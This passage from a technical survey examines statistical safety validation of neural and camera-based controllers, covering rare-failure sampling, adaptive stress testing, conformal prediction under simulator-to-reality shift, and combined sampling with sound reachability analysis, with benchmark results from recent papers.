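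| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10^-5 | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% | 14 million |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10^-5 | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% | 1.0 million |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10^-5 | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% | 0.6 million |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10^-5 | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% | 1.5 million |

The savings range from a factor of 12 to about 280, well short of the factor of more than a million in the ideal splitting example. The pendulum row also shows a missed mode. Cross-entropy found only one direction of fall, so its estimate was about half the true probability in trial after trial. The reference values came from 10 million crude runs, which for the pendulum contain only about 200 failures. These values are therefore uncertain by up to 7%, so the small errors of the state-dependent method may not be real.

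Newer work uses generative models to learn what failures look like. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to produce sequences of sensor errors that make a car collide at a junction. In each round, the model generates sequences, the simulator runs them, and the model is trained on those that brought the vehicles closest together. To check the results, they ran crude sampling on a computer cluster for three weeks. For vehicles approaching from the south, this sampling found 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs, a rate of 1.45 × 10^-6. Training the diffusion model for that case took 16 hours on one graphics card. They chose the level of sensor noise to get a reasonable number of failures, so the rates do not describe a real car.

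The model generates collisions but doesn't estimate how often they occur. A weighted estimate requires each sample's density under the proposal, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Normalising flows, another type of generative network, give this density exactly. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows that repel one another, which should help them cover separate failure modes.

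*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) studies a learned controller for a four-legged Go2 robot. The robot's baseline failure rate was about 3.6 × 10^-4, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 ordinary runs. At that rate, 50 trials on the physical robot would have less than a 2% chance of producing any failure. The evaluation uses importance sampling with a proposal distribution that keeps some probability everywhere, as a defensive mixture does.

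The rarest failure checked by crude sampling in these vehicle and robot experiments is a collision with probability 1.45 × 10^-6, about 1,450 times as likely as a failure with probability 10^-9. Claims that a failure has probability 10^-9 have to extrapolate from such tests or rely on a theorem's assumptions.

### Searching for failures

An engineer who wants to fix a controller needs examples of failures more than a failure rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two are search problems, and an optimiser can steer towards failures without tracking importance weights.

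Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose disturbances, rewarding sequences that end in failure and are as probable as possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applies the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find likely near misses. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first finds failures in a simulator that needs little computation, then adapts them to a more detailed one.

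Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, say that the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of all others. This is true of each failing run separately, but it puts no useful limit on their total probability. Suppose a gust pushes left or right with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the vehicle crashes if at least 75 pushes go right. Every sequence of pushes, including the most likely failure, has probability 8 × 10^-31. But so many sequences cause a crash that the probability of a crash is 2.8 × 10^-7.

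Search methods also tend to return the same failure repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing did this and also returned many crashes that no driver could have avoided. They changed the reward to favour more informative cases.

In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model on inputs and the resulting runs together, then use a learned score to steer it towards runs that are close to failure. If a failure needs both a one-in-1,000 input and a one-in-1,000 response to it, ordinary sampling takes about a million tries. Steering both at once raises the chance of sampling a failure, if the score ranks failures above safe runs. Khandait and colleagues report results as good as or better than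 those of existing tools on standard falsification benchmarks. The model doesn't have to represent the real system accurately, so the search is flexible, but the model's probabilities are not failure rates.

The zero-violation rule does not apply to steered runs or hand-picked test cases, even if none of them fails. The failures that a search finds can still help estimate a failure rate. An analyst can centre one component of a proposal distribution on each kind of failure, add a defensive share of nominal runs in case the search missed a kind, and then draw fresh runs from the mixture.

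## Allowing for differences between the simulator and the real system

Every guarantee so far applies to runs from the distribution that the analyst sampled, which in nearly all the experiments came from a simulator. Real vehicles have worn motors, late sensor readings and unmodelled gusts, so their runs follow a different distribution, which the conformal rank rule does not cover. Without a bound on this difference, called distribution shift, 99.99% coverage on simulated runs does not guarantee any level of coverage on real ones.

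A small change can break the toy loop's guarantee. Suppose a worn motor delivers only 90% of the commanded input, so that each step multiplies the state by 0.55 instead of 0.5. In the simulator, about 0.05% of runs leave the sampled set of ±0.59 at step one. With the worn motor, 1.6% leave it, so the claim of 99% coverage is false for the real system.

### Changing the controller or its surroundings

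The neural network is part of the loop, so retraining it changes the distribution of runs even if the simulator is perfect. A heavier payload or a windier site also changes it. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* measures this effect on a simulated linear system with five states. It calibrates three kinds of set on 100 runs with random starts and random inputs, at a 95% target, then tests them on runs with other starts and controllers. The table gives the share of test runs that stayed inside the sets for all five steps.

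| Change after calibration | Box around the states | Calibrated distance from the model's predicted sets | Calibrated prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 98.2% | 100.00% |
| Starts only at corners of the starting set | 73.8% | 62.1% | 99.98% |
| Feedback controller instead of random inputs | 83.0% | 97.0% | 100.00% |
| Corner start and a constant extreme input | 11.3% | 66.7% | 100.00% |

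The first two methods calibrate where the states lie. The third uses the linear surrogate described earlier, and the controller affects the surrogate's errors only through flaws in the model. This makes the third method more robust, but its reachable set has about six times the volume, or is about 1.4 times as wide in each coordinate.

The third method still requires the noise to keep the same distribution and the model's own error to be small. A windier site therefore invalidates this calibration too. If model error can change a score by at most ρ, raising the threshold by 2ρ restores the guarantee for every controller within the input limits. One ρ allows for model error in the calibration runs and the other for model error in the new run. Bounding ρ from data remains future work.

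### Robust conformal prediction

When the distribution may change in an unknown way, the analyst can assume a limit on the size of the change and calibrate for the worst case within that limit. Hashemi and colleagues did this in 2024, using a method by Maxime Cauchois and co-authors. They measure the change with an f-divergence,

D_f(P_real ‖ P_sim) = ∫ f( dP_real/dP_sim ) dP_sim ≤ τ,

where P_sim and P_real are the distributions of simulated and real scores, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio inside f shows how much more or less likely a score is in reality than in the simulator. If the two distributions agree, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. All the distributions within τ of P_sim form a ball, and the guarantee has to hold for each of them.

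Suppose a threshold covers a share c of simulated runs. To lower real coverage to v with the least divergence, an adversary would multiply all probabilities below the threshold by v/c and all those above it by (1−v)/(1−c), because f is convex. Real coverage can therefore fall to v only if

c·f(v/c) + (1−c)·f((1−v)/(1−c)) ≤ τ.

The smallest such v is the guaranteed coverage on the real system. The analyst increases c until this v reaches 1−ε, then chooses the score threshold that gives coverage c in simulation. A bound on the divergence between the simulated and real distributions of whole runs also suffices, because reducing each run to a score cannot increase the divergence.

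With f(z) = ½|z−1|, the divergence is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. "The score is below the threshold" is one such event, so

real coverage ≥ simulated coverage − τ.

A set with 95% simulated coverage and a shift of 0.15 has at least 80% real coverage. In the rank rule, the analyst accounts for a shift of τ by replacing ε with ε−τ. With τ = 0.00005, claiming 99.99% real coverage requires 19,999 calibration runs instead of 9,999. If τ reaches 0.0001, the same claim would require the set to cover 100% of simulated runs, which the analyst cannot establish from a finite sample. In 2025, Hashemi and colleagues allowed for a shift of 4% in the car powertrain, so they needed 99% simulated coverage to claim 95% real coverage.

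Other divergences have no such fixed limit but have the same problem. A Kullback–Leibler divergence (f(z) = z log z) of 0.001 corresponds to moving the mean of a Gaussian score by 4.5% of its standard deviation. To keep 99.99% real coverage at that divergence, the simulated miss rate must be about 1.7 × 10^-9, which requires about 600 million calibration runs.

### The 2024 experiments

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on the quadcopter and on a time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, an unstable system with two states. They first chose the permitted shift, then created a "real" system by increasing the simulator's noise until the estimated shift was just below the permitted one. For the quadcopter, they multiplied the noise variances by 1.8 and then by 2.2. For the oscillator, they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.1378. In the table, "plain" means calibration that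 ignores the shift.

| System | Target | Shift permitted / estimated | Runs within error bound, plain / robust | Runs inside flowpipe, plain / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, variance × 1.8 | 80% | 0.15 / 0.1445 | 70.9% / 88.6% | 100% / 100% |
| Quadcopter, variance × 2.2 | 70% | 0.25 / 0.2395 | 49.6% / 80.5% | 100% / 100% |
| Van der Pol | 77% | 0.225 / 0.2085 | 55.7% / 95.9% | 56.5% / 95.9% |

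The flowpipe itself fails only in the oscillator example. On the quadcopter, slack in the surrogate's reachable set and the Minkowski sum kept every test run inside the flowpipe, even when half of them exceeded the plain error bound. The oscillator starts from a box only 0.005 wide, so its flowpipe has little slack to compensate for the error.

The oscillator also shows that a total-variation bound can be nearly tight at one threshold and loose at another. The plain threshold lost about 21 percentage points of coverage, nearly the whole estimated shift. The robust threshold, set for 99.5% simulated coverage, lost fewer than four, because the extra noise mostly shifted probability at lower scores. But its miss rate rose about eightfold, from 0.5% to 4.1%. For a claim of 99.99% coverage, an eightfold rise would be serious even though it amounts to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

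### Finding the size of the shift

The guarantee depends on τ, which Hashemi and colleagues say has to come from data in practice. They estimated it by comparing 300,000 simulated runs with 300,000 runs of the shifted system, which was easy because the shifted system was also a simulation. A project with 300,000 real flights could use them to calibrate its flowpipe without a simulator.

Direct testing takes far fewer real runs. Under the zero-violation rule, 21 runs without an escape support the quadcopter's 80% claim with 99% confidence. For the oscillator's 77% claim, 34 runs with at most two escapes are enough, and the robust flowpipe would pass this test about 84% of the time.

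The problem extends beyond these experiments. Suppose a fraction slightly above τ of real flights suffer a fault that the simulator never produces. To rule this out with confidence 1−β, the analyst needs about ln(1/β)/τ real runs. Testing the finished set directly takes fewer, about ln(1/β)/ε, because τ must be smaller than ε. Estimating the shift can still be worthwhile if the estimate serves many sets, since a bound on the shift between whole runs applies to every set that the analyst later builds from the same simulator and controller. A reviewer can also use the formula in reverse, without any real data, to find how wrong the simulator could be before the claim fails. For example, a set with 99.5% simulated coverage keeps at least 95% real coverage for any shift up to 0.045.

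### Reweighting a known shift

If the analyst knows how the distribution has changed, they can weight each calibration run by the ratio of its likelihood in operation to its likelihood in simulation. This is weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors introduced in 2019. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* notes that it needs known likelihood ratios. Suppose the toy loop's simulated starts are uniform, but flight logs show that 90% of real starts lie in the outer half of the range. Outer runs then get weight 1.8 and inner runs 0.2. The threshold is the weighted quantile of the scores, with the new run's weight included. With these weights, 459 runs are about as informative as 280 equally weighted ones.

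Reweighting suits a change in starting states, where one ratio covers the whole run. Changes in noise are harder, because the ratios multiply over time steps. In the first quadcopter experiment, the shift was known exactly, but the product covers 1,200 noise values and its mean square is about 10^266. In the second experiment, the mean square is infinite. Reweighting would have been useless in both, because a handful of runs would have carried almost all the weight. It also cannot account for a fault that the simulator never produces, because no calibration run includes that fault.

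### Adapting during operation

Online adaptive methods, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, need no model of the shift. The system starts with a miss level ε₁ between 0 and 1, uses it to set the threshold for the next run, and updates it afterwards:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if run t left its set and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. An escape lowers the level and widens later sets, while runs that stay inside slowly narrow them. If the level reaches zero, the method returns the whole state space, so no escape can follow. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up the updates over T runs gives

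| average of e_t − ε | ≤ (1+γ)/(γT),

for any sequence of runs, including one that an adversary chooses. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, the average miss rate over 10,000 flights is at most about 3%. Bringing the bound to within 0.1 percentage points of the target takes about 201,000 flights.

This coverage guarantee is a long-run average and implies nothing about the next flight. A useless method that returned the whole state space 99 times and then an empty set would also have 99% average coverage. The system detects a change only when runs escape the predicted set, so the method suits a planner that can recover from a wrong prediction, but it cannot support a claim made before the first flight.

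### Bounding the gap with real runs

Another approach measures the gap between the simulator and the real system. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) draws pairs of state and input at random and takes the largest gap found. By the zero-violation rule, 459 pairs are enough to show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of further pairs have a smaller gap. The largest sampled gap is only a lower bound on the largest possible gap.

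Gaps measured per step accumulate, like the errors of a one-step surrogate. In the toy loop, a gap of at most 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.0175 after three steps, which widens ±0.27 to ±0.2875. But 1% of pairs have larger gaps, and the union bound adds that 1% at every step, so it gives no guarantee over 100 steps.

Comparing whole runs avoids both problems. The analyst flies 459 independent real flights, simulates each from the same start, and records the largest difference at any step of each flight. Let r be the greatest of these differences. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of real flights would differ from their simulations by more than r, so widening the set by r gives a real miss rate at most 1 percentage point above the simulated one. This r applies only to the controller and conditions tested. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*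 (2022) found that the measured gap for a walking robot could be used to distinguish environments, so a new site needs new measurements.

A single bound on the gap is also too loose in regions where the simulator is accurate. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the bound vary with state and input. In their motivating example, the controller of a wheeled TurtleBot robot used an earlier gap function that ignored randomness, and the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same start. The new function bounds the gap in the average next state, so variation around that average must be accounted for separately.

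Sangeerth and colleagues fit the function by covering the state space with small balls, sampling repeatedly at each centre, and using a Lipschitz constant for the states between centres. With ten balls per coordinate, a robot with three state variables needs 1,000 balls, but the quadcopter needs far too many, as it would with any grid. Their proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to only one state and input at a time. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.005, 400 repetitions give 99% confidence at one centre, but getting the same confidence jointly at 1,000 centres through the union bound would take 400,000 repetitions at each. The function compares a simple model with a detailed simulator, and they assume that the simulator is close to reality.

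### Results on hardware

Recent physical experiments give some idea of how large the shift can be. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), a policy that imitated expert flights was safe in 41% of simulated runs but only 25% of runs on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter. If these rates were exact, the total variation distance would be at least 0.16, more than the first quadcopter experiment allowed for. When the experimenters replayed a real collision in the simulator from just before impact, the vehicle avoided the obstacle. A policy trained with deliberate disturbances was about as safe on the real quadcopter as in simulation, so the size of the gap depends on the controller as well as the simulator.

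The largest of these tests concerns a camera system outside any control loop. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) took a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from an image, calibrated it on rendered images and tested it on photographs of a laboratory mock-up. At a 90% target, coverage was 80.4% under diffuse light and 66.0% under a direct lamp. In 18.1% of the lamp images, the computed set looked normal but excluded the true pose, so a monitor would not have detected the error.

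Under the same lamp, a 70% target gave 1.5% coverage and a 95% target gave 96.8%. The first result implies a shift of about 0.68 between the score distributions, so a total-variation bound could guarantee no more than about 27% coverage at the 95% target, even though actual coverage there did not fall below the target. A total-variation bound can therefore be valid but far too pessimistic at the level the analyst cares about.

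Chenni and colleagues then used an image-translation network to make the rendered images look like the photographs, and recalibrated on the translated images. Coverage at the 90% target rose to between 92% and 94%, though it stayed slightly below the 95% target. In the example images, the regions around the satellite's key points grew from a radius of about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The translation network needed real images from the same lighting conditions but not their true poses. Chenni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the remaining shift without labelled real images.

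*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes closer to a calibrated control loop. One of the method's developers watched 100 simulated quadcopter flights and marked 52 as unsafe, and conformal prediction turned these labels into a warning threshold. The modified policy stayed below the threshold in simulation but occasionally exceeded it in real flight. With only five real flights per configuration, even a run with no violations would rule out only violation rates above 45%, at 95% confidence.

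## Combining sampling with sound reachability analysis

Engineers usually know some parts of a control loop much better than others. For a car, they may have the equations of motion and the controller's weights, but no equation for how a camera image depends on the car's position. They can then use a sound tool for the known parts and sample only the rest. Surrogate inflation divides the work this way. Lin and Bansal's corrected value functions reverse the order, with a safe set learned first and then tested in simulation. The schemes below differ in what they prove and what they sample.

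| Scheme | Proved | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging simulated runs | the enlarged runs cover all starts, if the divergence bound is right | how fast neighbouring runs move apart |
| Replacing a camera-based controller | the reachable set under a small substitute controller | the gap between the two controllers |
| Bounding perception error | the reachable set for all errors within the bound | the perception error |
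| Learning the dynamics | the predicted states are safe with a margin | the prediction error and the share of starts that pass |

### Adding a sampled bound to a proof

Suppose the toy loop's controller reads its state from a camera with error v(k), so that x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.5v(k) + w(k). In calibration, the error stays within ±0.1 throughout the run with probability 0.99. A sound tool takes this bound as given and computes sets of ±0.65, ±0.475 and ±0.3875 for the first three steps. The argument has two premises:

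if |v(k)| ≤ 0.1 at every step, then x(k) stays in the computed sets;

P( |v(k)| ≤ 0.1 at every step ) ≥ 0.99.

Together they show that a run stays in the sets with probability at least 0.99. As with surrogate inflation, the true probability may be higher because the sets may be larger than necessary, but the argument proves only the 0.99 bound. Although the tool covers every starting state between −1 and 1, the bound applies to the average probability over starting states.

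If the proof relies on several sampled bounds, the union bound applies, so two bounds that each hold with probability 0.99 both hold with probability at least 0.98. Confidence levels combine in the same way, so two calibrations at 99% confidence give at least 98% joint confidence.

The second premise must concern the states the loop visits. Suppose engineers calibrate the camera only at states within ±0.5, where its error never exceeds 0.1. Beyond ±0.5, glare makes it read the state as 0.4 closer to zero than it is. From a start at 0.9, the controller brakes too weakly, and the state after one step is 0.65 + w(0), which is outside the computed set half the time. With uniform starts between −1 and 1, about 11% of all runs leave the set at step one. The 99% claim is therefore false, even though the tool's proof is correct and the calibration is correct on its own data.

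The same error can arise less visibly if a human driver, or a controller that reads the true state, collects the calibration runs. Camera errors would steer the real loop into states that those runs never reached.

### Enlarging simulated runs

A discrepancy function bounds how far apart two runs can be at time t, given the distance between their starting states. Without disturbances, the toy loop halves the distance between two runs at every step. An analyst can simulate four runs, from −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and use each to represent all starting states within 0.25 of its own. After three steps, enlarging each end state by 0.25/8 in both directions gives four intervals that together are exactly the noise-free reachable set, [−0.125, 0.125].

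An analyst who has the equations can prove such a bound. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) describes how the tool C2E2 proves bounds that each apply only to a small part of the state space, which keeps them tight. The result is sound, and the method's main weakness is the computation it requires. Dividing the range of each of the quadcopter's six varying starting coordinates into four would take 4,096 runs.

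Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, learn the bound from simulations instead. Their tool, DryVR, handles systems that switch between modes, such as an engine controller with modes for startup, normal running, high power and sensor failure. The user supplies a graph of the permitted switches and their timing, and a simulator for the behaviour within each mode. DryVR looks for constants K and γ such that

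|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ K e^{γt} |x(0) − x′(0)|

for any two runs x and x′ in the same mode. Taking logarithms turns this into a problem about points in a plane. At each time t, a pair of runs gives a point whose height is the logarithm of the ratio of the later distance to the initial one. Any line above all the points gives valid constants for the sampled pairs, with slope γ and intercept ln K.

Fan and colleagues report that 15 to 20 simulated runs typically gave a bound that held for nearly 100% of simulations. DryVR then took a few minutes to verify each of their automotive benchmarks, which included emergency braking and lane merging, or find a counterexample. Fan and colleagues also give conditions under which safety over a short sequence of modes implies safety over any number of repetitions.

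The final guarantee is that the flowpipe contains every run if the learned bound is correct. A theorem from learning theory limits the share of pairs that violate the bound, but 20 runs are too few for a strong limit. The bound is a line with two adjustable numbers, so the scenario formula requires 662 independent pairs to show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of pairs violate it. Using each of the 20 runs once gives ten independent pairs, which limit the share only to about 50%. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the figure of nearly 100%, which was observed on the benchmarks.

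The method is weakest in the step from random pairs to the flowpipe, because the flowpipe uses the bound only for starts close together. If starts are uniform between −1 and 1, just under 1% of random pairs lie within 0.01 of each other. A bound that holds for 99% of random pairs could therefore fail for every pair the flowpipe uses. Testing the finished flowpipe on 459 fresh runs would avoid this problem but would support only a coverage claim. DryVR also assumes that a start and a mode completely determine the run, which excludes random disturbances.

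GoTube, by Gruenbacher and co-authors, statistically bounds how far runs diverge in continuous-time systems, including those with neural controllers. A Lipschitz constant that holds for the whole starting set is usually much too large for most of it. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), a paper on imitation learning, GoTube instead bounds local constants with a margin based on a quantile. Each sampled start then covers a surrounding patch, called a cap, which can be larger where the local constant is smaller. The resulting tube is meant to contain every run from the starting set at a stated confidence level. The estimate of the local constants is the weakest part of the method, because a small region where runs diverge sharply may contain no samples. Padded hulls also depend on a Lipschitz constant, but it must be proven rather than estimated.

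### Small substitutes for a camera-based controller

A controller that reads images may have hundreds of thousands of inputs, far too many for sound tools to handle. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) verify small networks that imitate such a controller but read the state directly. Unlike surrogate inflation, this method replaces only the controller and keeps the plant's equations.

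1. Run the camera-based loop from random starts, and record its states and control inputs.
2. Train a small network to reproduce those inputs from the states.
3. Use the sound tool POLAR to compute the reachable sets under the small network.
4. Run both loops from the same fresh starts, and score each start by the largest distance between the two runs at any step.
5. Enlarge the reachable sets by a conformal bound b on this score.
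6. Where the result is inconclusive, train another small network for a smaller region of starts and repeat.

Training is also designed to keep the small network's Lipschitz constant low, since a network whose output changes slowly with its input is easier to verify. If a weight update can improve both accuracy and the constant, it follows a direction between the two gradients. If the goals conflict, the update moves towards accuracy only as far as it can without increasing the constant, to first order.

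Let R(k) be the reachable set under the small network, and B the ball of radius b. The final guarantee is

P( x(k) ∈ R(k) ⊕ B at every step ) ≥ 1 − α,

where x is a run of the camera-based loop from a random start and α is the allowed miss rate. If several small networks cover separate regions of starts, the miss rates don't add up. Each run starts in only one region, so the overall miss rate is a weighted average of the regional ones.

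*Bridging Dimensions* (Ruchkin and Geng, 2024), a poster on the same work, summarises the results for an inverted pendulum, a cart with a pole and a car on a hill. With 4 to 10 small networks, the F1 score was 5 to 20 percentage points higher than for a purely data-driven method. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of "safe" verdicts that are right, and was at least 0.95. Recall is the share of truly safe cases that the method verifies. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but precision is the more important figure for a safety case because a wrong "safe" verdict is usually much worse than an inconclusive one.

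The main weakness of Geng and colleagues' method is that its conformal bound covers only a random initial state, whereas they set out to show that the loop reaches its goal from every initial state in a set. They also assume that a state always produces the same image, which excludes changes in lighting unless the state includes them.

A second version of the method bounds the difference between the two controllers' inputs and treats it as a disturbance. The proof needs this difference at states that the camera-based loop visits, but the paper describes collecting the data along runs of the small network. If the camera-based controller leaves those runs, the inputs may differ by much more than they did in the data, which is the same calibration error as in the toy loop. The version that compares whole runs from the same start avoids this error and also performed best in the experiments.

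### Perception errors that depend on the state

Many vehicles use one network to estimate the state from an image and a separate controller to act on the estimate. The analyst can then bound the estimation error and leave everything else to a sound tool. A single bound for the whole run is often loose because the error varies. For instance, a camera may blur at high speed, or a laser scanner may be less accurate near a corner. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the state space into regions S_1 to S_M and calibrate a separate error bound η_i for each. A run's score for a region is its largest perception error while it is there. Each bound has to satisfy

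For each i from 1 to M, the probability that the error exceeds η_i at some step while the state is in S_i is at most α_i, where α_1 + … + α_M = α.

Here the shares do add up, because one run can pass through every region. With probability at least 1−α, a run never exceeds the bound of the region it is in. The sound tool then computes sets for all errors within those bounds, and the final guarantee is

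P( x(k) ∈ X̂(k) at every step ) ≥ 1 − α.

Using more regions allows tighter bounds where perception is accurate, but leaves each region a smaller share of α. Waite and colleagues give every region an equal share and choose the boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. It minimises the error bounds, with extra weight on regions that runs visit often and on early time steps, because early errors have longer to accumulate.

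Their test case is the car on a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a 400 by 600 pixel image, and a small neural controller uses this estimate and the true speed. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps with blurred images, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions and α = 5%, each bound is the tenth-largest of 1,500 scores. The time-based bounds in the table come from the method of Cleaveland and colleagues, described earlier.

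| Perception error bound | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| One per time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| One for each of seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| One for each of seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The sets in the table cover only runs that start in the middle fifth of the calibration interval. All the runs that exceed their bounds could start in that fifth, so the guarantee there falls from 95% to 75%. In a separate comparison over the whole interval, where the 95% guarantee applies, the seven optimised regions still gave tighter sets than the time-based bounds at every step.

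*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) also optimises the shares α_i. Suppose that reducing one region's share from 2.5% to 1% raises its error bound from 0.02 to 0.025, while increasing another's from 2.5% to 4% cuts its bound from 0.5 to 0.3. The sets become much tighter, and the shares still add up to the same total. On the hill problem with seven regions, optimising the shares made almost no difference, with a total set size of 4.362 for optimised shares and 4.360 for equal ones. The best time-based result was larger, at 5.508, but took 48 hours of computing, compared with 256 for the state-based method. With only two or three regions, the state-based sets were larger than the best time-based result.

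The second test simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car, with a laser scanner and a conventional steering controller, taking a corner over 50 steps. The best state-based result had a total set area of 2.456 m², about 0.5% smaller than the time-based method's 2.469 m². The verified distance from the walls improved more, from 19.8 to 20.95 cm. The state-based sets were slightly smaller even though their error bounds held in more test runs, 97.5% compared with 94.6%.

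The hill problem takes the extra computing time because some reachable sets overlap several regions, and the tool has to follow each case separately. The car's steering, which switches between full left and full right, multiplies the cases further. Geng and colleagues therefore group similar sets and enclose each group in one larger set. This keeps the analysis sound but makes it less tight. Limiting the car analysis to 25 sets per step instead of 300 cut the time from 212 to 49 hours, but raised the total area to 3.885 m² and reduced the verified distance from the walls to 9 cm.

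The weakest assumption is that conditions in operation match those in calibration. Both papers calibrate on runs of the same loop that they verify, so the bounds apply to the states it visits, but a new controller needs a new calibration. Waite and colleagues leave data from other controllers, and the gap between simulation and reality, to future work. The blur tests a change from the training images but not from the calibration images, which have the same blur as the test images. Parts of the state space with no data take their error bound from a neighbouring region. This has little effect on an average over runs that rarely go there, but it provides no evidence about perception there. The proof also assumes that the plant's equations are exact, and the car model ignores tyre slip.

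### Training a controller with conformal bounds

If the plant's equations are unknown too, the analyst can learn them. ReCORS, the 2026 method by Ma and colleagues, trains a network to predict the next state and a controller to earn a high reward while staying safe. A third network estimates the conformal error bounds during training, because exact ranked scores would not give the optimiser usable gradients. Training penalises the controller for unsafe states within these bounds. At first the controller must stay safe for only a small number of steps, which increases when it meets the safety target or after a fixed number of training rounds.

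Verification uses fresh data, so the approximations in training don't affect it. Ma and colleagues calibrate a bound on the prediction error over the whole run, using 1,000 runs and a miss rate α of 10%. They then predict runs from N = 2,000 new starts and count the number V for which no unsafe state lies within the error bound. Their guarantee is

P( safe throughout ) ≥ ( V/N − √( ln(2/δ)/(2N) ) ) · (1−α) · (1−δ),

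with δ = 0.05. The square root allows for chance in the sample of starts. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the result is at most 0.83.

The least justified factor is 1−α. Multiplying by it assumes that the error bound holds with probability 90% from every start, but conformal calibration gives 90% only on average over starts. The failures could all occur on starts that passed, so the calculation has to subtract α from the share that passes instead of multiplying that share by 1−α. When every start passes, this barely changes the result, but when half pass, it lowers the guarantee from 0.40 to 0.35. The last factor, 1−δ, mixes confidence into the probability. Stating the 95% confidence separately would raise the maximum guarantee to 0.87.

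Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other training methods in seven settings. For a cart balancing a pole, none of the other methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second, while ReCORS gave one for at least 50 steps. In the drone tasks, some other methods matched its guarantees, but only because their drones learned to stay almost still, which earned little reward.

A direct test can support a much stronger safety claim from the same data. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs became unsafe, the zero-violation rule would give 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of runs are safe. The conformal analysis is more useful for training, because it provides a margin to improve, and for checking the predicted runs against a new obstacle. This check does not require running the real system again, provided that the controller does not react to the obstacle.

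## Measuring the gain in speed and dimension

Published times for verifying the quadcopter range from seconds to hours, and the fast ones come from more than one kind of method. In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues reported a reachability time of about 7 seconds for their surrogate method, after 2 hours 25 minutes of training. In 2026, one sound tool verified a noise-free version of the benchmark in 33 seconds, and another took 58 minutes. These times are for different tasks, so they can't be compared directly.

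### What a comparison has to hold fixed

The best recent evidence on sound tools comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every entry on the same server. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The results also show how much running times and verdicts can change when one part of the task changes.

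- **Controller.** In one benchmark, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds with a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained to tolerate uncertain states.
- **Starting set.** JuliaReach could not verify the quadcopter from positions and velocities within ±0.4. It succeeded from ±0.004, a set with a trillionth of the volume. CORA's "verified" entry for a cart balancing a pole covers 40% of the range of each of four coordinates, or 2.6% of the volume.
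- **Feedback timing.** Three tools verified a pendulum whose controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously, and it found a violation.
- **Disturbances.** An aircraft benchmark requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools fix a rule for choosing one. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach verify safety if the pilot always picks the middle value, and find a near collision if the pilot always picks the worst.

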